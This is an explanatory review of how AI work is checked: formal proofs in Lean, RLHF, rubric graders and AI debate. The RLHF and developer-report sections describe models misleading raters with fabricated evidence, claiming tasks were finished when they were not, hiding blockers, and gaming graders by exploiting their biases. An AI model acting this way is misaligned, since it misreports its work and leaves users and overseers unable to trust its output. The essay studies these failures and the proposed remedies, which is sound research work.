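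How much people have to read depends on the definitions, not the length of the proof. Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis in one line, using a definition of the zeta function that experts had already checked. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement in Lean depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the important definitions, and thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The existence of a proof is reasonable evidence against a mistake that would make the theorem false, but much weaker evidence against one that would make it easier to prove.

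AI is quickly adding to libraries of formalised mathematics. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics, but warn that formalising everything as fast as possible would probably do lasting damage.

A correct formal proof is also weak evidence that the written proof beside it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the code compiled, which confirmed the theorem but not the written proof.

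OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches between OpenAI's paper and its Lean code. For one estimate in the proof, the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function where the Lean code needs five. They do not claim that the paper's version is wrong, and the Lean code still establishes the main theorem. But Lean has not checked the paper's version of the estimate, which matters to a mathematician who wants to use it elsewhere.

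### Convincing proofs that were wrong

An expert still has to read a proof that has no formal version. For *Gödel Test* (2025), Moran Feldman and Amin Karbasi gave GPT-5 five fairly easy conjectures from their own field, combinatorial optimisation. It nearly solved the three easiest, and for one of them it found a valid result that refuted what the researchers had expected. It failed on the other two, although on the hardest it chose the algorithm they had in mind before analysing it incorrectly. Feldman and Karbasi found the errors because they knew the field well enough to check each argument.

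In the First Proof challenge of February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. OpenAI at first thought its model had probably solved the second problem, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. The organisers could compare the model's proof with one they already had, which is rarely possible when an AI solves an open problem.

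OpenAI's large release in October also had errors. Buzzard reports that three of the papers without Lean code have been retracted because of a sign error. Three out of 722 is a low rate, but like the count of reverted code changes, it includes only errors that somebody has noticed.

AI can also find mistakes in human work. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove a more general version of the hypothesis without AI. Another expert had been reading it for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that within about eight hours, several people had found problems in the draft using AI models. An expert can check a reported error by examining a particular step, which is much less work than reading 940 pages. If the models had found no problems,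 that would have been weaker evidence that the proof was right.

Formal checking is also becoming more practical for ordinary papers. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check their own results in Lean. The mathematician still has to make sure that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove.

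### True results that their authors do not understand

Alpöge has not mastered large parts of the Riemann proof. A written version drafted with Claude was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. In late November, Maier wrote that nobody could explain the whole proof.

A computer-checked proof can be useful even if no one understands it. For example, thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and with such a proof of it they would no longer depend on an unproved assumption. But mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, so that they can use the same ideas on other problems.

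The Jacobian counterexample shows that people can check a result without understanding why it holds. For the determinant to be constant, up to 1,329 coefficients have to vanish, and the calculation confirms that they do but doesn't show why. Tao gives a more elementary version of a geometric explanation that came after the counterexample. It starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The product is a cubic, which usually splits into three linear factors. Any of the three can serve as the linear polynomial, with the other two making up the quadratic. Three different pairs therefore give the same cubic, just as three different starting points give the same result in the counterexample. Tao still does not have a completely satisfying explanation for one remarkable step.

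A correct proof used to be good evidence that its author understood the subject, because almost no one could produce one without that understanding. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) makes the same point about university students, whose correct working no longer shows that they have learned the method. Universities and conferences now need other ways to find out what people understand.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying new submission policies for its 2027 meeting. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, and each paper needs a video of an author explaining the work. The conference makes submissions public under their authors' names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. The public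 list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) describes a hiring proposal from a group of theory faculty. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier works, and test how well the candidate understands them.

These rules reduce the incentive to mass-produce correct papers. A video is a fairly weak test, since an author can rehearse an AI-written script. An interviewer can ask an unexpected question, such as what would go wrong if one assumption were dropped, but must know enough to ask it and judge the reply. That is practical for a few job candidates but much harder for 1,665 papers. Lean cannot settle the fuzzy question of which results matter, just as it cannot check research whose conclusions nobody can state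 formally.

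## Training on human approval: models that learn to look right

Developers can't use a test or proof checker to determine whether a cover letter is persuasive or an explanation is clear. To train AI on such tasks, they have long relied on people's judgments of its answers, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was" names George W. Bush, then rambles about the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Training on human ratings is one of the methods used to make such a model answer the question.

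The training has three steps. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many of these choices to predict which answers people will like. Reinforcement learning then trains the AI to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This last step uses the reward model instead of human raters because people could not rate answers as fast as the AI produces them.

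The AI therefore learns from an imitation of people's opinions, which will probably overlook the same mistakes as the raters do.

### How approval can rise while accuracy stays flat

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Raters notice the mistake in 20 of the wrong answers and miss it in the other 20, so they approve 80 answers. Training then discourages answers like the 20 they rejected. The AI can earn the same reward by replacing a rejected answer with a right one or with a wrong one whose mistake raters miss.

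| Invented figures, per 100 answers | Before training | 15 rejected answers become right | 15 rejected answers become wrong in a way raters miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 75 | 60 |
| Wrong, and raters notice | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong, and raters miss it | 20 | 20 | 35 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Detection rate | 50% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Wrong answers among those approved | 25% | 21% | 37% |

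A developer who sees only the approval rate cannot tell the last two columns apart. The outcome probably depends on which change is easier for the model to learn. If the model can work out the answer, getting it right may be the simplest way to win a rater's approval, but otherwise the only way may be to make the mistake less obvious.

### Wen's experiment

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, who could read the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students with experience in the programming language had ten minutes to judge a program, and could write and run their own tests.

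For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

| | Reading, general preferences | Reading, similar arguments | Programming |
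|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers accepted, before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted, after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |
| Raters' error rate, before training | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Raters' error rate, after training | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings, and in the second, raters ended up doing worse than chance. Raters don't seem to have become careless. They earned more for correct judgements, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

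Even before training, the model made up evidence, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing. On a question about academic publishing, it made up statistics that a rater then gave as a reason for agreeing.

The trained model's programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27 per cent of the full test set. The earlier model's program passed 58 per cent of the full set, but its clearer layout made its mistake easy to find.

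When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning as such. But the experiment covered only two tasks and used small models that are now very old.

### A failed replication

Other researchers found a more serious problem when they tried to build on the experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, report that the code for the reading task cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length during training. By their estimate, this made 86 to 88 per cent of the questions impossible to answer. The reward model did not see the passage at all. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can only guess and argue well. When they reran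 the training, the model chose the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

They then restored the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50 per cent.

This replication covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human raters. When the researchers cut the passages again and kept their other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result. In the programming task, the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but nobody retrained that model to see how much this mattered.

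*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that widely used training software often shortens texts, and that they hid the passage from the reward model because real raters have no time to read long documents. The second point has some merit, since nobody can read several thousand words carefully in three minutes. The first is weaker, because shortening the texts is a fault even if it is common, and the original paper presented its training as standard without mentioning the cuts.

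The experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary training on ratings makes models misleading. It is better evidence that training can still make a model more persuasive when the model cannot find the right answer and the reward does not distinguish it from wrong ones, and that people then accept more of the model's mistakes. Those conditions are artificial in a reading test but arise naturally with questions that nobody can yet answer. Repeating the human study with full passages and a current model would show how far the result extends.

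Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general risk, and say it has already appeared in products whose developers trained on users' feedback. Flattery is the best-known example. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable. It also cites an analysis of Anthropic's rating data, in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Users can easily notice excessive flattery, but a developer who spot-checks a few persuasive wrong answers may be persuaded by them too.

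### Greenblatt's complaint

Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes newer models whose work often looked better than it was. Greenblatt had mainly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks that a program could not easily check, the models often skipped the harder parts, said they had finished and played down problems. Their reports tended to list everything they had done, sometimes with neat ticks.

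In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without testing the new functions. Its report presented this as a way to keep the program compatible. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually converted the program, it said it had not.

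Asking the model whether it has followed all the instructions is therefore an easy check, and Greenblatt finds that it typically works. It works better here than it did for *Carr v. Gateway*, perhaps because the question is about work the model has just done rather than a fact about the world. But when Greenblatt required the model to declare that it had completed a checklist before it could stop, it sometimes did so without doing the work.

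A second AI reviewer caught many problems, but it sometimes accepted the first AI's report even when Greenblatt had told it exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Runs that cheated could achieve less than honest ones and still look better to a reviewer. Using measures designed for these faults, Greenblatt solved about 80 per cent of one problem and half of a related one.

Greenblatt blames the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. If a grader notices a failed attempt but not a missing part, a model gets a higher score by leaving the part out and not mentioning it. Over many tasks, this could produce a general tendency to try to look successful. Greenblatt does not think the models are carrying out a plan or sabotaging the work.

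This evidence comes from one person's experience and conversations with other users, and Greenblatt did not measure how often the problem happened across a fixed set of tasks. The tasks were also unusually hard, and agents often worked on them alone for long periods. Greenblatt expects people who closely supervise ordinary programming to have much less trouble.

Some people who have seen the same behaviour think it is a habit. On this view, declaring a task finished once earned a reward, and the model now does it whether or not it helps. This would explain why the behaviour continues after a user has made clear that they hate it, since a model flexibly pursuing the user's approval would stop. Greenblatt's explanation is fairly similar and attributes most of the behaviour to a jumble of learned tendencies. But when Greenblatt ruled out one excuse for stopping early, the model often gave another,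 which looks less like a fixed reflex.

Greenblatt concedes that lack of skill may also explain some cases. A model that relaxes a difficult requirement without saying so may not have understood it. This explanation is less convincing when the model identifies the flaw as soon as someone asks.

Cost-cutting is another possible cause. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, quotes Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, who says that human graders favoured long answers because they looked thorough. Long answers are expensive, so developers then trained models to be concise, and Singhal thinks too much of this training makes models do less than users ask. Nolan also describes a user who asked Claude Code to check and correct 80 files. Claude Code reported finishing all 80 but had opened only 11.

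Greenblatt gives a 70 per cent chance that such behaviour will be much rarer, or at least no longer a leading obstacle, by April 2027, and a 45 per cent chance that it will have almost disappeared by then. Those forecasts assume tasks about as demanding for future models as Greenblatt's were for Opus. Greenblatt thinks similar problems will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and quick human checks help little, including much AI safety research.

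### What developers report

Developers can measure false claims of success without judging the quality of the work by giving a model an impossible task, because any claim to have completed it must be false. According to Nolan, OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its coding agent Codex sometimes made such claims. Greenblatt cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model cheated on about 20 per cent of impossible tasks even when clearly instructed not to. Earlier models cheated at a similar rate.

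In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported much better results for a different kind of misbehaviour. On difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted targets in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI ran this test without the safeguards it adds to its products. The result doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra reports its work honestly, because a model can stay within its permitted targets and still exaggerate what it has achieved.

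Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. On most other alignment tests the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the omissions under the heading "Blocker Deception".

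Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports a similar complaint from some early testers, who saw the models stop before finishing a task, despite impressive benchmark scores. OpenAI thinks some of these testers missed last-minute improvements, but accepts that the models could be better to use.

These tests measure different things, so their percentages can't show which company's models are more honest. The results roughly fit Greenblatt's expectation that faults that are easy to notice and measure will improve first. A model that uses a forbidden target leaves a record, but a report that doesn't mention that a file was missing looks just like a complete one.

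### AI graders with written criteria

The main remedy for vague human ratings is a rubric, a list of specific criteria that an AI grader checks one by one. A rubric can cover tasks with no single right answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that ordinary training on tests is a special case, in which the rubric has only one criterion. The score is usually

score = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₖgₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ),

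where w is the weight of each criterion and g is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. For a question about a sudden, severe headache, a rubric might give 5 points for telling the patient to get emergency care, 3 for asking about a stiff neck and 2 for mentioning a possible bleed. An answer that does the first and last of these scores 7/10, or 0.7.

The grader can make mistakes, and training can teach a model to exploit them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer medical and scientific questions. They graded the answers with either a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and had three leading models from different companies check the grading.

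With the weak grader, the model's training score kept climbing while the three judges' scores improved much less and then levelled off. On medical questions, the share of the weak grader's newly credited criteria that all three judges rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent over the stages of training. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Both graders gave undeserved credit in the same ways, such as when an answer met only half of a criterion, implied the required point without stating it or just touched on the right topic.

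A stronger grader did not make up for what the rubrics left out. The three judges preferred the medical model trained with the stronger grader to the original on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness.

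The likely reason is that about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something. Rubric writers can list what a good answer should include much more easily than every way it could be false, padded or misleading. As training went on, answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. AI judges often favour long answers, so that bias is unlikely to explain why they preferred the shorter original answers.

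Mahmoud and colleagues did not prove that the rubrics' emphasis caused the decline, and they trained each model only once. Their judges were also AI models, which may share blind spots with the graders.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the cause more directly. They treat a grader's score as

score = true quality + the grader's bias + random error.

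The researchers planted known biases in an AI grader so that they could separate the effect of the bias from the rest of the score, which normally nobody can do. One version gave a bonus to answers that contained self-praise, and others rewarded particular words, a pious tone or a certain format. In six of eight tests, the model being trained learned to exploit the bias. Its score kept rising while its score without the bonus levelled off or fell.

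On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with no planted bias. After training with a bonus for self-praise, it scored 36.1, lower than before training. Models picked up a bias sooner when good answers already tended to have the rewarded feature, which is also when a developer would find the bias hardest to notice. Wang and colleagues cite reports of self-praise and flattery in ordinary training with rubrics. A grader that rewarded self-praise could teach a model to write the kind of confident report Greenblatt describes, though nobody has shown that this happened with Claude.

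Researchers have proposed several fixes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so the rubric varies during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to correct faulty rubrics before training begins. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal in the model's probabilities that shows roughly when real improvement has stopped, so a developer can stop training before the model gets worse.

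Leaving out some of a rubric's criteria at random cannot supply a criterion that was never there. A person or another AI has to notice which faults the rubric does not penalise. For medical questions, doctors could look for these faults by judging a sample of answers without the rubric. This is much harder when even experts cannot judge the answers, which is why some researchers want AI systems to point out the flaws in each other's arguments.

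## Debate between AIs as help for a judge who cannot check

An AI can help people judge an answer by pointing out flaws they cannot find themselves. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes AI critics that OpenAI trained to comment on code ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and then compared critiques of it, noting which ones made up bugs or raised trivial complaints. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but they also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and raised fewer false alarms.

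A programmer can often expose an AI critic's false alarm by running the code, but someone who cannot tell a real flaw from an invented one is left with a second AI output to check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that another AI answer the critic, and the critic reply, until the disagreement is small enough for a person to settle.

### From a big question to a small one

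In a debate, two AIs state their answers to the same question and then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which AI gave more true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser, so each AI gains by exposing the other's errors. After training, the AI can answer questions without a debate. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

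Irving and colleagues use counting prime numbers as one example. In a small version, a judge who has time to test only one number must decide how many primes there are from 1 to 32. The right answer is 11, but an AI called Alice says 12. Alice must then say how many primes are in each half of the range, and a second AI, Bob, picks the half with the wrong count. They repeat this on the chosen half until one number is left for the judge to test.

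| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–32 | 12 | 6 in 1–16, 6 in 17–32 | 17–32 |
| 17–32 | 6 | 3 in 17–24, 3 in 25–32 | 25–32 |
| 25–32 | 3 | 1 in 25–28, 2 in 29–32 | 25–28 |
| 25–28 | 1 | 0 in 25–26, 1 in 27–28 | 27–28 |
| 27–28 | 1 | 27 is prime, 28 is not | 27 |

The judge divides 27 by 3 and rules for Bob. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but the counts for the two halves must add up to the disputed total, so at least one of them is always wrong. For numbers up to about a billion, the debate would take 30 splits instead of five, and the judge would still test only one number.

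Most questions do not divide so neatly. In another of Irving and colleagues' examples, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can then concentrate on the passport and ignore the beaches and the weather. A judge who stopped listening after Alice's objection would have chosen Alaska, so the debate should continue until one AI has nothing more to say, even if the judge feels sure earlier.

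### What a limited judge could decide

If the judge is a computer program that must work quickly, it can answer the questions in P on its own. With one AI supplying solutions for it to check, it can handle NP. Irving and colleagues prove that with debate it can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Alice's answer to a question q is right if

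∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1,

where H is the judge's verdict and the x's are the statements. In words, Alice has an opening statement x₁ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₂), Alice has a further statement x₃, and so on until the judge accepts Alice's answer.

The theorem assumes that both AIs argue perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge follows a fixed procedure without mistakes. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with human judges and real AI systems.

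Later theory shows that the judge needs to read very little of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob points to one faulty step. For a calculation with s steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for about a million steps. Twenty of them identify the step that Bob disputes, and the other three give its result and its two inputs. The judge can read so little only because Bob has searched the whole calculation, so if Bob misses the error, the judge will too.

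### Testing judges who know less than the AI

To test such methods, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the judge does not. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues had people use an AI model to help answer difficult exam questions and questions about long stories they didn't have time to read. The participants talked with the model rather than watching a debate, but they still did better than the model alone or people without it.

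This result is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right, and a person knows the answers to 20, including five that the model gets wrong. The person can score 80 by answering those 20 and accepting the model's answers to the other 80, without assessing any of its arguments. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Bowman's data in *Confirmation Bias* and found signs of this strategy on the exam questions. Participants who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6), and those who sent none did best. This pattern may also have arisen because harder questions led to longer conversations, and it did not appear for the stories.

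To test debate, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had two AIs read a story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not see the story but saw short quotations that had been verified against it. According to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety via Debate*, human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time with debate and 60 per cent without it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that earlier experiments with human debaters and only one or two turns had found no significant benefit.

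A verified quotation gives the judge a new, reliable fact, but an AI that knows more than its judge about surgery or number theory often has no such quotation to offer. In another study from 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave AI judges a wider range of tasks. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but otherwise the results were mixed. Debate could make the judge less accurate, particularly when the judge was much weaker than the debaters.

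How much debate seems to help also depends on what it is compared with. Many experiments compare it with "consultancy", in which one adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy of this kind is easy to beat, because a judge who always agrees with the adviser does no better than chance. Real AI models are usually right more often. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues let an old model, GPT-3.5, give the answer it favoured. The model alone got 75 per cent of the questions right. People who discussed the questions with it got 69 per cent right, and people who also read short arguments for both answers got 73 per cent. So even with the arguments, people did no better than if they had accepted the model's answer.

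### Human judges since 2025

Judges may also have strong opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of judges with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and climate change. Longterm Wiki reports that debate improved their accuracy by 4 to 10 per cent compared with a single adviser.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments, with 507 people. The researchers chose ten unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Others questioned a single adviser instead of reading a debate.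 The researchers also tested weaker AI models as judges, and the results below are for models that were not given mistaken beliefs.

| Judge | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

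The improvement among people is statistically significant, but they were still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time on questions with two possible answers. The debate group started below 50 per cent, so random guessing would have raised its score. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. The AI judges probably knew many of the facts already, so a debate had less to add.

A developer could get more accurate verdicts from people by keeping only the confident ones. Across the groups that had read debates in Carro and colleagues' study, 61 per cent of all verdicts were correct, compared with 75 per cent of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. But only 28 per cent of verdicts were that confident. Combining several people's votes and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy from 46 to 65 per cent.

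Debaters can also sway judges with style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026), 369 people judged AI-written debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to include jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early claim meant to anchor the judge. This shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right.

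Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the average effect of such fallacies may be smaller than the one they measured. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged. A real opponent could have pointed out the fallacy, which is the main protection debate is supposed to offer. The experiment shows that debate judges can be manipulated, but not how well a good opponent could protect them.

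### Training with an opponent

Most of these experiments use debaters that have not been trained to win debates. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve maths problems by rewarding solutions that a weaker AI judge accepted. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

When the model had no opponent, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, much as in the experiments with rubrics. The model learned to add comments that looked as if the judge or a critic had written them. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30 per cent complete.

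Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to also play a critic, rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic, and it held up through much more training. Rewarding right answers directly gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without a critic and training on right answers. The stability is more useful than the modest gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

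Although the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, it received more reward for attacking them, and late in training it rarely conceded. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. With an even weaker judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply then restored accuracy almost to its level with the stronger judge.

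In a separate test, the researchers rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. This is some evidence against the hope that the truth is naturally easier to defend. Kenton and colleagues also warn that fuzzy tasks may be harder than maths, because a judge may struggle more to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

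A full debate may not always be necessary. In a June 2026 update to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that debate worked better than a single adviser in code, logic and maths when the judge was capable enough. The pairs that benefited included Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as its judge. In an earlier version of the post, they found that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and that removing the later replies made almost no difference. The replies did help in Kenton's experiment, where training had taught the critic to bluff. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking that the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and that the judge tests the critic's claims instead of trusting them.

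### Flaws that neither side can find

The main theoretical objection is that Bob may know an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. Suppose x is the product of two huge prime numbers, and Alice claims that x is prime. A quick test shows that it is not, but the test does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them with an ordinary computer. Alice divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. One of these ten claims is false, but Bob would have to factor x to find out which. If he disputes the wrong range, Alice wins the debate with a false answer.

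In this example the judge could run the quick test and ignore the debate. The danger is greater when an AI has good reason to doubt a long argument but no simple test to show the judge. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It arose unplanned in experiments that Barnes described in 2020.

One solution is to make Alice write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) takes this approach, which lets an honest debater win with limited computing power. But for a large program, Alice would have to explain in advance why every part of the code works, which loses much of the time debate was meant to save.

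Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still breaks a claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, now says how likely each part is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice chooses a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and they break that part down in the same way. At the end, a person judges a claim small enough to settle directly. Alice's reward for spotting an error in Bob's estimates increases with the size of the error.

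Bob can say that exactly one of Alice's claims about the ten ranges is false, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of being that one. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably choose a true claim, and Bob's 90 per cent estimate that it is true will be only 10 percentage points too low. If Alice hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, Bob's error shrinks to about one point. Alice therefore gains very little from a flaw that neither of them can find, and Bob can still say that x is not prime.

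This also lets Bob defeat some sound arguments by casting a little doubt on many of their parts. To win with a true answer, Alice needs a stable argument, meaning one where small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion can change with a probability of at most ρ × ε, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

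Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In a proof with ten steps that must all hold, a 10 per cent chance of error in each step can make it certain that one of them is wrong, so ρ is 10. The method is therefore better suited to conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence than to delicate chains of reasoning.

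Alice must also be able to answer every part correctly. If Alice can't, or has no stable argument, the method may reject a true answer, but an honest Bob can still defeat a false one. Safety depends more on two other assumptions, that the person's final judgement is right and that training teaches both AIs to play well.

Training may be difficult because the reward for honesty can be tiny. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debate breaks a claim into parts. With d = 5, this minimum is about 1/4,000 for the drug studies and 1/1,000,000 for the ten-step proof, while the last round is worth up to 1. Bob's work also grows quickly, and the upper limit on it in the theorem's proof rises roughly eightfold for each extra part Alice divides a claim into.

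The theory itself has been hard to check. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who are now among its authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version uses a new definition.

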